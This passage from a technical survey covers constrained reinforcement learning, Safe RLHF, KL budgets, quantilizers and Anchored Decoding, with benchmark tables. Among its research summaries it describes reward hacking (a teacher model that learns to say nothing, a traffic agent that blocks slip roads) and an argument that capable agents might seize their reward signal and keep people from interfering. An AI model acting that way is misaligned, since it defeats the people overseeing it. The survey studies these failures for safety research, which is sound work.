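| Closest policy with no failures | 0% | 0% | 0.693 |

The A/B decision has a soft cost-to-go of 0.134 under this λ, of which 0.05 is the expected failure and 0.084 is the divergence from the base policy, converted into units of cost. If the decision comes late in a longer task, this cost makes earlier actions that lead to it somewhat less likely, even though the agent will usually choose A when it gets there.

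### Language models with tools and users

Filtering is safe for ordinary text generation, where Russo points out that the copied policy produces exactly the filtered distribution. This no longer holds when part of the transcript comes from another source, such as a search engine, a program or a person. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that involve chance.

An agent that repairs a server might make a backup first or apply its fix immediately. The immediate fix sometimes destroys data. If a developer keeps only the transcripts in which nothing broke and trains on them, the lucky immediate fixes stay in the training set as examples of good work. Training on only the agent's own turns does not solve this, because luck has already affected which transcripts remain. Training on the tools' replies as well would also teach the model to expect lucky replies.

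A single answer can have the same problem if the check is random, for instance when a test passes only some of the time or a language model grader's verdicts vary. An answer that passes half the time then keeps half its weight.

If the developer can reset the environment, one remedy is to try an action several times from the same state and keep it only if it succeeds every time. With one trial, this is the ordinary filter. With five trials, B in the A/B example passes all five with probability 1/32, so its share falls to 3% and the real failure rate to 1.5%. Averaging the cost over many trials and tilting by that average approaches the correct policy for a cost limit.

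Rejection sampling while the agent is working avoids this problem if failures can be undone. For instance, the agent might work on copies of the server, and the developer could discard every copy in which something broke. The outcome the developer keeps then comes from the filtered distribution. The method fails when an action, such as sending an email, has effects outside the copy.

Prompts are a simpler case. A prompt is the world's first move, which projecting separately for each prompt already holds fixed.

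### From relative entropy policy search to constrained policies

Reinforcement learning researchers developed their own versions of minimum relative-entropy updates, mostly to keep training stable. In 2010, Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altun introduced relative entropy policy search. It maximises expected reward while limiting the relative entropy between the new distribution of states and actions and the one in the data. It also requires the new distribution to be consistent with how the environment moves between states, which rules out distributions where an action succeeds more often than it really would.

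In 2018, Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which splits each update into two steps. The first computes an ideal policy by exponentially tilting the current one towards actions with a high expected future reward. The second trains a neural network to imitate that policy, and also limits KL divergence so that the network doesn't change too much in response to one batch of data. *V-MPO* (2019) adapted the method to learn from the current policy's trajectories instead of a store of older ones.

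These methods have a reward but no separate safety limit. A constrained Markov decision process adds one. It has the states, actions and world defined earlier, a reward and a cost for each step, and a cost limit d. The task is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below d. Both totals usually discount later steps slightly. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published an early deep-learning method for this task, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), in 2017. CPO approximates the reward, the cost and the KL limit near the current network's parameters. Errors in these approximations often push the policy over the cost limit, and CPO then needs extra steps to recover.

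Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoided most of these approximations by bringing the two-step approach to constrained problems. Their method, FOCOPS, first ignores the network and asks for the best policy of any kind that respects the cost limit and stays within a KL limit of the current policy πₖ. The answer is again a tilt,

π*(u|s) = πₖ(u|s) exp([R(s,u) − λ C(s,u)] / η) / N(s),

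where R and C are the expected future reward and cost after taking action u in state s and then following πₖ. The KL limit determines η, and the cost limit determines λ. FOCOPS then trains the network by minimising KL(π‖π*), a mode-seeking fit. Solving for η and λ exactly would take too much computation, so in practice FOCOPS keeps η fixed and raises λ after the cost has been too high.

In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) reached the same tilt by treating control as inference. They ask which permitted actions an agent most likely took, given that it earned a high reward. This question could lead to the error in the A/B example, since a high reward may be due to luck. Liu and colleagues avoid that error by considering only distributions that share the world's true transition probabilities, which then cancel.

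CVPO solves for both η and λ at every update, which is a convex problem with a unique solution in most cases. It then uses a mass-covering fit to train the network to make the ideal policy's actions more likely, while limiting KL(πₖ‖π). If this KL limit is tighter than the first, the next ideal policy is guaranteed to meet the cost limit, however bad the fit was. The guarantee covers one update from a policy that already meets the cost limit, and it assumes accurate estimates of R and C. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the two steps to a policy that takes the cost limit as an input, so one trained agent can work under different limits.

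FOCOPS and CVPO differ from a true minimum relative-entropy update in two ways. First, they compute the cost-to-go as if all later decisions still followed πₖ, whereas the soft cost-to-go accounts for those decisions improving too. Second, they limit the KL divergence only within each update, so the final policy can end up far from the initial one. The second difference matters more when the goal is to preserve a pretrained model's behaviour, unlike in robotics tasks that start from an untrained network with no useful behaviour to lose.

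### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on simulated robots. Six tasks rewarded walking or swimming under a speed limit, set at half the speed an unconstrained agent reached. Two others rewarded moving around a circle without leaving a safe zone. They compared FOCOPS with CPO and two Lagrangian methods, PPO-L and TRPO-L, which subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjust the multiple during training. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost, over ten random seeds.

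| Task (cost limit) | PPO-L | TRPO-L | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.1) | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah (152.0) | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Hopper (82.8) | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid (20.1) | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 29.7 / 24.7 | 21.2 / 28.6 | 20.3 / 23.9 | 31.9 / 25.3 |
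| Walker2d (81.9) | 2,074 / 81.7 | 1,153 / 80.8 | 1,040 / 78.1 | 2,486 / 81.3 |
| Ant, circle (50) | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 391 / 50.0 | 966 / 49.9 |
| Humanoid, circle (50) | 1,025 / 50.3 | 698 / 49.6 | 671 / 47.9 | 1,106 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS earned the highest reward on seven of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-L earned slightly more but exceeded the cost limit by almost 9%. FOCOPS also exceeded the limit, marginally on HalfCheetah and by about 3% on Swimmer. CPO was the only method that met every limit, but its reward was usually much lower.

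Liu and colleagues report that CVPO reached the same reward as other methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer constraint violations during training. This reduction matters if a robot learns in the real world, where each violation can do damage.

More recent methods concentrate on the cost limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces C-TRPO, which replaces the KL divergence with one that grows without bound near the edge of the safe set, so that every policy within the allowed distance is safe. This holds when costs are known exactly, but a real agent must estimate them. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares methods on nine tasks. C-TRPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on three of them, reaching 34.8 in the worst case.

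CSPO, the method proposed by Belouadah and colleagues, addresses a delay in Lagrangian methods. The multiplier λ grows only after the cost has been too high for a while, and by the time λ is large enough, the policy may already be safe, so the agent swings between unsafe and overly cautious behavior. CSPO adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the network and weaker where a large step could overshoot. CSPO uses the KL divergence only to decide when to stop an update early.

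On PointGoal, a navigation task, CSPO reached a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while FOCOPS reached 15.6 at a cost of 30.8. FOCOPS also exceeded the cost limit on Humanoid, Swimmer and CarGoal, but on HalfCheetah it stayed within the limit and reached a return of 2,871, well above CSPO's 2,008. FOCOPS had stayed close to its limits in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so these rankings seem to depend heavily on the tasks, software and settings.

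### Safety filters that correct single actions

All these methods limit an average. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) notes that such methods typically do not make each trajectory safe during training. Engineers who need every action to be safe often put a filter between the policy and the machine. A shield that blocks unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the others is the equivalent of token masking. It removes B in the A/B example, but, like masking, it does not steer the agent away from situations in which few safe actions remain.

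Another kind of filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Engineers also call this projection, but it uses Euclidean distance to change a single action, while an I-projection uses relative entropy to change a whole distribution. Suppose a policy picks a steering angle uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees, and angles above 5 degrees are unsafe. The I-projection is the uniform distribution from −10 to 5. The filter turns every angle above 5 into 5, so the car steers at the edge of the safe range a quarter of the time. The engineer's choice of distance measure determines the replacement action, regardless of which safe actions the base policy preferred.

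The filter gives a much stronger guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe only if some policy can keep the system safe at all later times. Computing the set of safe actions in advance requires a good model of the system, which engineers may have for a drone but not for a conversation.

The filter also makes learning harder. If it limits steering to 5 degrees, it changes angles of 6 and 9 degrees to 5, and the agent can't tell from the result that 6 was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They compared two designs, one that treats the filter as part of the environment and one that builds it into the policy and passes the training signal through it. Aliasing harmed learning more in the second design, because the training signal is zero in the direction that would make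 the action safe. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction helps, and with suitable remedies the second design matched or beat the first in a range of environments.

Projecting an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one can take too long for a fast controller when the safe set has a complicated shape. Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, train a network to make the correction. On small optimisation problems, the network took a fraction of a millisecond and gave a permitted result close to 100% of the time, but it can't guarantee one. Cao and colleagues apply the projection to the controller's network weights rather than its actions. They start from a simple controller known to be safe and shrink or redirect each training update until the new network passes a set of safety tests. Their experiments were small, and the safety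 guarantee covers only the situations tested.

### Helpfulness under a cap on average harm

In 2023, Dai and colleagues brought the constrained approach to chatbots with Safe RLHF. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and two models learn to predict these judgements. One gives a reward r and the other a safety score g. Training then maximises

average of r − β KL(π‖a), subject to average of g ≥ 0,

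using a Lagrangian method like PPO-L. For a given multiplier λ, the ideal result is the usual KL-regularised optimum with r + λg as the reward. The developer sets the required level of safety, and training searches for the λ that meets it.

The procedure is complicated because it trains two scoring models and then adjusts λ while the chatbot is still changing. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) simplifies it. Since exp((r + λg)/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(λg/β), a developer can first train for helpfulness and then train the result for safety, with β/λ as the new penalty coefficient. In theory the order makes no difference, because each step is a tilt of fixed strength. The earlier warning that meeting one requirement after another can undo the first applies to projections onto fixed levels, whose order generally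 does matter. The required λ is the one that solves the joint problem.

Each step can use a method that needs no separate scoring model. Wachi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. They started from Alpaca-7B, as Safe RLHF did, and trained on more than 30,000 expert judgements covering 14 categories of risk. They set β to 0.1 when helpfulness came first and to 0.01 when safety came first. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with the base model's, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative prompts for safety. They kept the two sets separate because, in early trials on provocative prompts, GPT-4 had rated safe models as more helpful than people did.

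DPO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety made the model much less harmful and only slightly less helpful, and it beat the Safe RLHF models on both measures. KTO followed by DPO also worked well, but DPO followed by KTO did significantly worse, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Reversing the order of the two DPO steps gave broadly similar results, with some visible differences that the theory does not predict. All these results come from small models judged by a language model.

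Finding the right λ remains difficult because each candidate value requires another round of training. Wachi and colleagues suggest training one deliberately over-cautious model and averaging its weights with those of the helpful model. This should work because averaging the two models' log-probabilities and rescaling would give exactly the tilt for an intermediate λ, and averaging the weights approximates this with little compute. In the experiments, their method worked better than averaging a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety.

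Errors in the learned scores can still make the policy much worse. Wachi and colleagues' bounds on lost reward and safety violations contain a factor that grows exponentially with the error divided by β. With β = 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.1 in the combined score multiplies part of the bound by about 7.4.

Even if every answer is scored accurately, a cap on average harm permits rare severe cases. Suppose the harm score is negative for harmless answers and positive for harmful ones, and its average must not exceed zero. If 999 answers score −0.1 and one scores 99, the average is −0.0009 and the model meets the constraint. The average also runs over prompts, so harmless answers about cooking can offset dangerous answers about poisons.

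Limiting the average cost gives slightly better protection in the robot benchmarks, because their costs cannot be negative. If the average cost is at most d, the probability of a cost of D or more is at most d/D. With an average of at most 0.01, an accident that costs 10 has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. This bound does not hold for scores that can be negative, like those in Safe RLHF, because the negative scores of harmless answers can offset the high scores of harmful ones.

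Scores derived from comparisons also measure severity poorly. In the standard model, the difference between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people judge one to be worse, not how much worse it is. If nearly everyone judges both a mild insult and instructions for a poison to be worse than a polite reply, the insult and the instructions can have similar scores.

A developer can limit these problems by applying the constraint to each prompt separately and capping the probability of severe harm. But the cap is hard to check because rare failures seldom appear in samples, which also makes them hard to train away. To show with 95% confidence that severe harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 answers, a developer would need to sample about 300,000 answers and find no cases.

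## Limiting divergence from a trusted model: the silent teacher

Every method so far requires someone to define bad behaviour with a filter, a cost function or a score. When nobody can list the bad behaviour in advance, developers often choose a base model they trust and limit how far training can move the new model away from it. They hope that anything the trusted model hardly ever does will also be rare in the new model.

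### What a budget of K nats allows

A KL budget is a fixed upper limit K on KL(π‖a), usually for a whole output or episode. Take any event, such as "the answer explains how to make a poison", with probability ε under the base model and P under the new one. Sorting all outputs into two groups, those with the event and those without, can't increase the divergence, so

P log(P/ε) + (1−P) log[(1−P)/(1−ε)] ≤ K.

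The part P log P + (1−P) log(1−P) is never below −log 2, and the part −(1−P) log(1−ε) is never negative. What remains is

P ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/ε).

With K = 10 and ε = one in a million, the bound is 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%, which a model can reach by tilting the base model towards the event, using all 10 nats. With a budget of 13.8 nats, which is log(1/ε), the event can happen every time.

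A hard projection protects much better against events its filter doesn't cover, because it makes no event more than 1/Z times as likely. Its divergence is −log Z, so we can compare the two kinds of limit at the same divergence.

| Divergence from the base model | One-in-a-million event, highest probability under a KL budget | Highest probability under a hard projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 nats | 1.2% | 1.11 in a million |
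| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

The first row shows the divergence needed to exclude the harmful answer in the four-answer example. A model trained only to stay within 0.105 nats of the trusted model could instead make a one-in-a-million event about 12,000 times as likely.

KL budgets are weak here because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of an act's rarity. A forum post, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, derives a similar limit, and a commenter points out that an act with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the trusted model uses only ln(10¹²), or 27.6 nats, of the budget. The post adds that the probability of catastrophe can grow in proportion to the budget K, while the reward may grow only with √K, so a larger budget can increase the danger faster than the benefit. The commenter suggests letting the new model choose only among the trusted model's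 most likely actions. This would block a single drastic act, but not a harmful text in which every word is an ordinary choice.

### When the trusted model is an imitation

The ε in the bound is the event's probability under the base model. But developers often trust the people whose behaviour the model learned, and the model only approximates them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between the model and those people can make a KL budget unreliable.

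Let τ be the behaviour of the trusted people. Training a model to imitate them makes KL(τ‖a) small. This is a mass-covering fit, so it hardly penalises the model for giving a little probability to actions they never take. If the model takes such an action once in a million times, this adds only a millionth of a nat to KL(τ‖a). A policy within 10 nats of the model could then take the action 76% of the time, even though the policy's divergence from the trusted people would be infinite.

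An imitator should keep such probabilities above zero, because it is uncertain what people would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized Bayesian imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that might have produced the people's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations start out more credible. Its weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicted what people did.

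Their theorem is about an event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum expected reward and whose divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, is at most Δ log 2 nats. Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a number that sets the target level of reward, plus a constant for the code that plans ahead. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead, which is a looser limit than its proof supports.)

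The proof takes each program in the imitator's collection and builds a second one that behaves exactly like the first until the event happens, then pursues reward. The second program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before then can change their relative weights. When the event happens, the reward-seeking programs together still hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is then at most Δ log 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

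This argument doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved, and it depends on the amount of training data only because more data leaves fewer simple events that are still new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the benefit of more data grows extremely slowly, because the description length of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching the trillionth time step is a new event that takes few bits to describe. Until such an event occurs, an agent can imitate people without using any of its budget.

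The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues expect this of very capable agents, because the surest way for them to get high reward may be to take control of the reward signal and keep people from interfering. The theorem shows that such a policy can fit within the budget, but not that training would find it. Δ could also be large. If it were 1,000 bits, the policy would need up to 693 nats, far more than a budget of 10 or 20. But that figure covers the agent's whole future, and an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 693 nats in about 69,000 tokens.

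Some other measures of closeness, such as total variation distance, are worse than KL divergence. Under a total variation limit of c, a policy can take an action with probability c even if the base model never takes it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base model imitates people perfectly. A KL budget at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base model.

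### The silent teacher

To look for this effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The student was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, and the teacher's base model was also Mixtral. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token transcript.

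A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to constrain it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the teacher from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a KL budget into the policy. Before each token, the network set the share of the remaining budget to use, and its output was mixed with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence equaled that share. The total budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats per conversation during the first half of training.

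With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier treated as neutral and scored 0.5, and the short turns left room for many more. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, silence added very little divergence, because Mixtral assigns high probability to further empty replies once a conversation is full of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted in still more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but the teacher used almost all of it to move in that direction and partly succeeded.

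GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance in a long conversation, because the model can diverge once to enter a new pattern and then stay in it with almost no further divergence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total instead.

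Mixtral's imitation of teachers may be to blame for the silent teacher, since a limit based on real conversations might not have allowed it. A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that its base model does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the silent teacher is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Their claim is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data, not a measurement.

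The experiment supports only part of the theory, by showing that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, with little divergence from the imitator. The theorem's pattern is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction, whereas the experiment's pattern, silence, is simple in itself. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

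### A projection from the same imitator

A hard projection of the same imitator starts with the same unfounded probabilities, but no optimiser searches for the most rewarding ones. If the filter removes a tenth of the imitator's outputs, an action that people never take becomes at most 1.11 times as likely. Silent teachers would remain about as rare as they are in Mixtral's own conversations.

This protection disappears if the filter accepts only episodes with a rare achievement, such as nearly the maximum reward. After a simple new event, the imitator assigns at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight to reward-seeking behaviour. If ordinary behaviour reaches that reward less often than that, most of the accepted episodes will come from reward-seeking, and conditioning will produce the behaviour that the KL budget failed to prevent. A developer would have some warning, because Z would be tiny. A model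 trained to approximate the projection can also exceed the 1/Z limit, as GUARD can.

### An imitator that asks for help

To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues replace the imitator with a more cautious one, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had introduced for a different purpose. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

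For example, suppose one plausible model assigns a 70% probability to the person replying to a message and 30% to waiting, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator then replies with probability 60%, waits with probability 30% and asks with probability 10%. If one model assigns 100% to replying and the other assigns 100% to waiting, the imitator always asks.

The set includes every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as credible as it. If α is small enough, the true model of the person stays in the set forever with high probability. The imitator's probability for each action is then never higher than the person's. Lowering the probabilities in the denominator of a divergence makes it larger, so any policy within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the person. The imitator assigns zero probability to actions the person would never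 take, so no finite budget allows them.

The cautious imitator asks for help less and less often. The sum of its cubed probabilities of asking over all time is finite, so the probability goes to zero. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had it recommend restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the human adviser. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

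Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, because tracking every plausible model of a person takes far too much computation. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the networks might all fail to account for the same possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and staying close to human behaviour may limit how far the agent can surpass it. Even a perfect imitator would not fix the first weakness of KL budgets. If the person does something once in a million times, a 10-nat budget still lets the agent do it up to 76% of the time.

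Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the open-mindedness of Bayesian prediction, rather than a KL budget, to make an agent cautious. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss, −L, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. Whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor acts instead. They prove that the agent's own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. For this guarantee to hold, L must double for each extra bit in the event's description, and a larger L makes the agent hand over control more readily. The agent also avoids harmless novelties and, like the Bayesian imitator, cannot be computed exactly.

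### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The silent teacher exploited a gap in the imitator, but a KL budget can also fail with a perfect base model if the reward sometimes has enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true value plus an error and study how the result depends on the error's tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Incomes and earthquake sizes are common examples.

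Suppose errors in the reward give the base model's outputs a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy could produce outputs with rewards above t one time in 1,000 and otherwise copy the base model. With t = 10,000, this adds at least 10 to the average reward with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats, although 99.9% of the outputs are no better than before. With t = 1,000,000 and one such output in 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence is under 0.0002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the tail were exponential, e^(−t), the first policy's divergence would be about 10 nats, and raising t further would not reduce the divergence for the same gain.

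If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the outcome is much better. If the true value also has no upper limit, the best policy achieves a true value that grows without limit as β, the weight on the divergence penalty, falls towards zero.

Hard constraints are no safer in this respect. Kwa and colleagues also study conditioning on a reward above a threshold, which is a hard projection. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to the base model's average if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. Most accepted outputs are then ordinary outputs with a huge error. If the error is independent of the true value and the tails are light enough, the average true value of the accepted outputs keeps growing.

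To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, which is too little to justify that much divergence.

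These results are mildly reassuring about the reward models of the time, but light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the errors probably aren't independent of true value. The theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and the best policy for a given penalty may be a different one. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward, and the pass/fail rewards used for formal proofs are already capped.

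### Chi-squared limits and quantilizers

Limiting the χ² divergence instead of KL, as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes, penalises rare behaviour more heavily. Over samples from π, KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/a, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus one. With a χ² limit of 1, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model can reach a probability of about 0.1%. Every policy that meets this limit also has a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats from the base model, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats alone would allow the event to reach 6.8%. Raising the event's probability to 76% takes a χ² divergence of about 580,000.

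Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to guarantee improvement in the true reward, which nobody can measure during training. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation r under the base policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, average speed normally goes with short journeys. An agent trained only to raise average speed breaks this link by stopping cars on the slip roads so that the motorway flows freely. If gains are counted in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

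true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1−r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a measured gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

The guarantee covers both the states the agent reaches and the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions. They estimate this divergence with a second network. The table shows the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

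| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

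The two ways of measuring KL are the same for the chatbot because it gives a single answer. Including states made a large difference in the glucose task, while switching from KL to χ² usually made a small one. KL on states alone did best in the pandemic task, at −10.24. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. χ² penalizes rare skills as heavily as rare disasters, so it suits base policies that are already competent.

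A quantilizer limits the ratio π/a directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces quantilizers with the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and isn't penalized for causing a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base model's actions by measured reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base-model probabilities. It is therefore a hard projection with Z = q, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base model.

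Quantilization limits even harms that nobody has listed. If the base model's unmeasured harm averages k, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the base model's actions causes at most k/q on average. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee when one knows only k and that the measured reward never understates true performance. If it can understate performance by any amount, the guarantee disappears. The factor 1/q also multiplies over separate decisions. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base model, so it is safer to rank whole plans.

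Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the base. Agents that maximised the measured reward exploited its flaws in all three, and quantilizers outperformed them. Only the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) clearly outperformed plain imitation, and only on one control task. On the other control task and pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, but the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations.

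### A budget against copying

KL budgets give more useful guarantees when the unwanted behaviour is extremely improbable under the trusted model and keeps using up the budget as it continues. Copying long passages of copyrighted text meets both conditions. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) combine a capable "risky" model, which may have memorised books, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Their main pair was Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma 1.8B, a small model they trained for this purpose.

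At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model among those within a small KL budget of the safe one. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

p(v) ∝ safe(v)^w × risky(v)^(1−w),

where v is the next token and w is just large enough to meet the budget. Because KL divergences add up along a text, the budgets for single tokens also limit the divergence of the whole output. Tokens on which the models agree use little, and the method saves the rest for later. It also starts with less if the prompt contains tokens that the risky model finds much more likely than the safe one does, since this suggests a memorised text and copying tends to begin early.

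Suppose the safe model would give each token of a novel a probability of about 5%. A 200-token passage then has a probability of about e^(−600). With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, or 100 in total, the event bound limits the chance of copying the passage to 17%. The silent teacher used the budget once and then needed almost no more, but copying a novel keeps using it because the safe model has never seen the next sentence. Anchored Decoding also doesn't train an optimiser to look for efficient ways to use the budget. The guarantee still weakens quickly as the budget grows. At 3 nats per token, the bound for this passage is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. He et al. tested settings from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, so at the looser settings the evidence of reduced copying has to come from measurements.

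The experiments measured copying on passages from 16 novels and accuracy on requests for biographies. The table compares methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models.

| Method (Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B) | Share of factual claims supported | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Blocking word sequences found in a retrieved text | 0.37 | 3.18 |
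| Taking common words from the safe model | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Anchored Decoding also scored best at this level of protection for the other five model pairs. Telling the risky model not to copy barely reduced copying. The combined system ran only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone, because the safe model is small.

He and colleagues also tested a version that limits the largest ratio between the new model's probability and the safe model's, instead of the average logarithm of that ratio. With a total limit of 100 nats, the new model can make any text at most e^100 times as likely as the safe model does. The chance of copying the 200-token passage is therefore at most e^(−500), compared with 17% under the KL budget. This version balanced fluency and copying better than the KL version, but its biographies were less accurate.

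## What happens to useful behaviour when the constraint is strong

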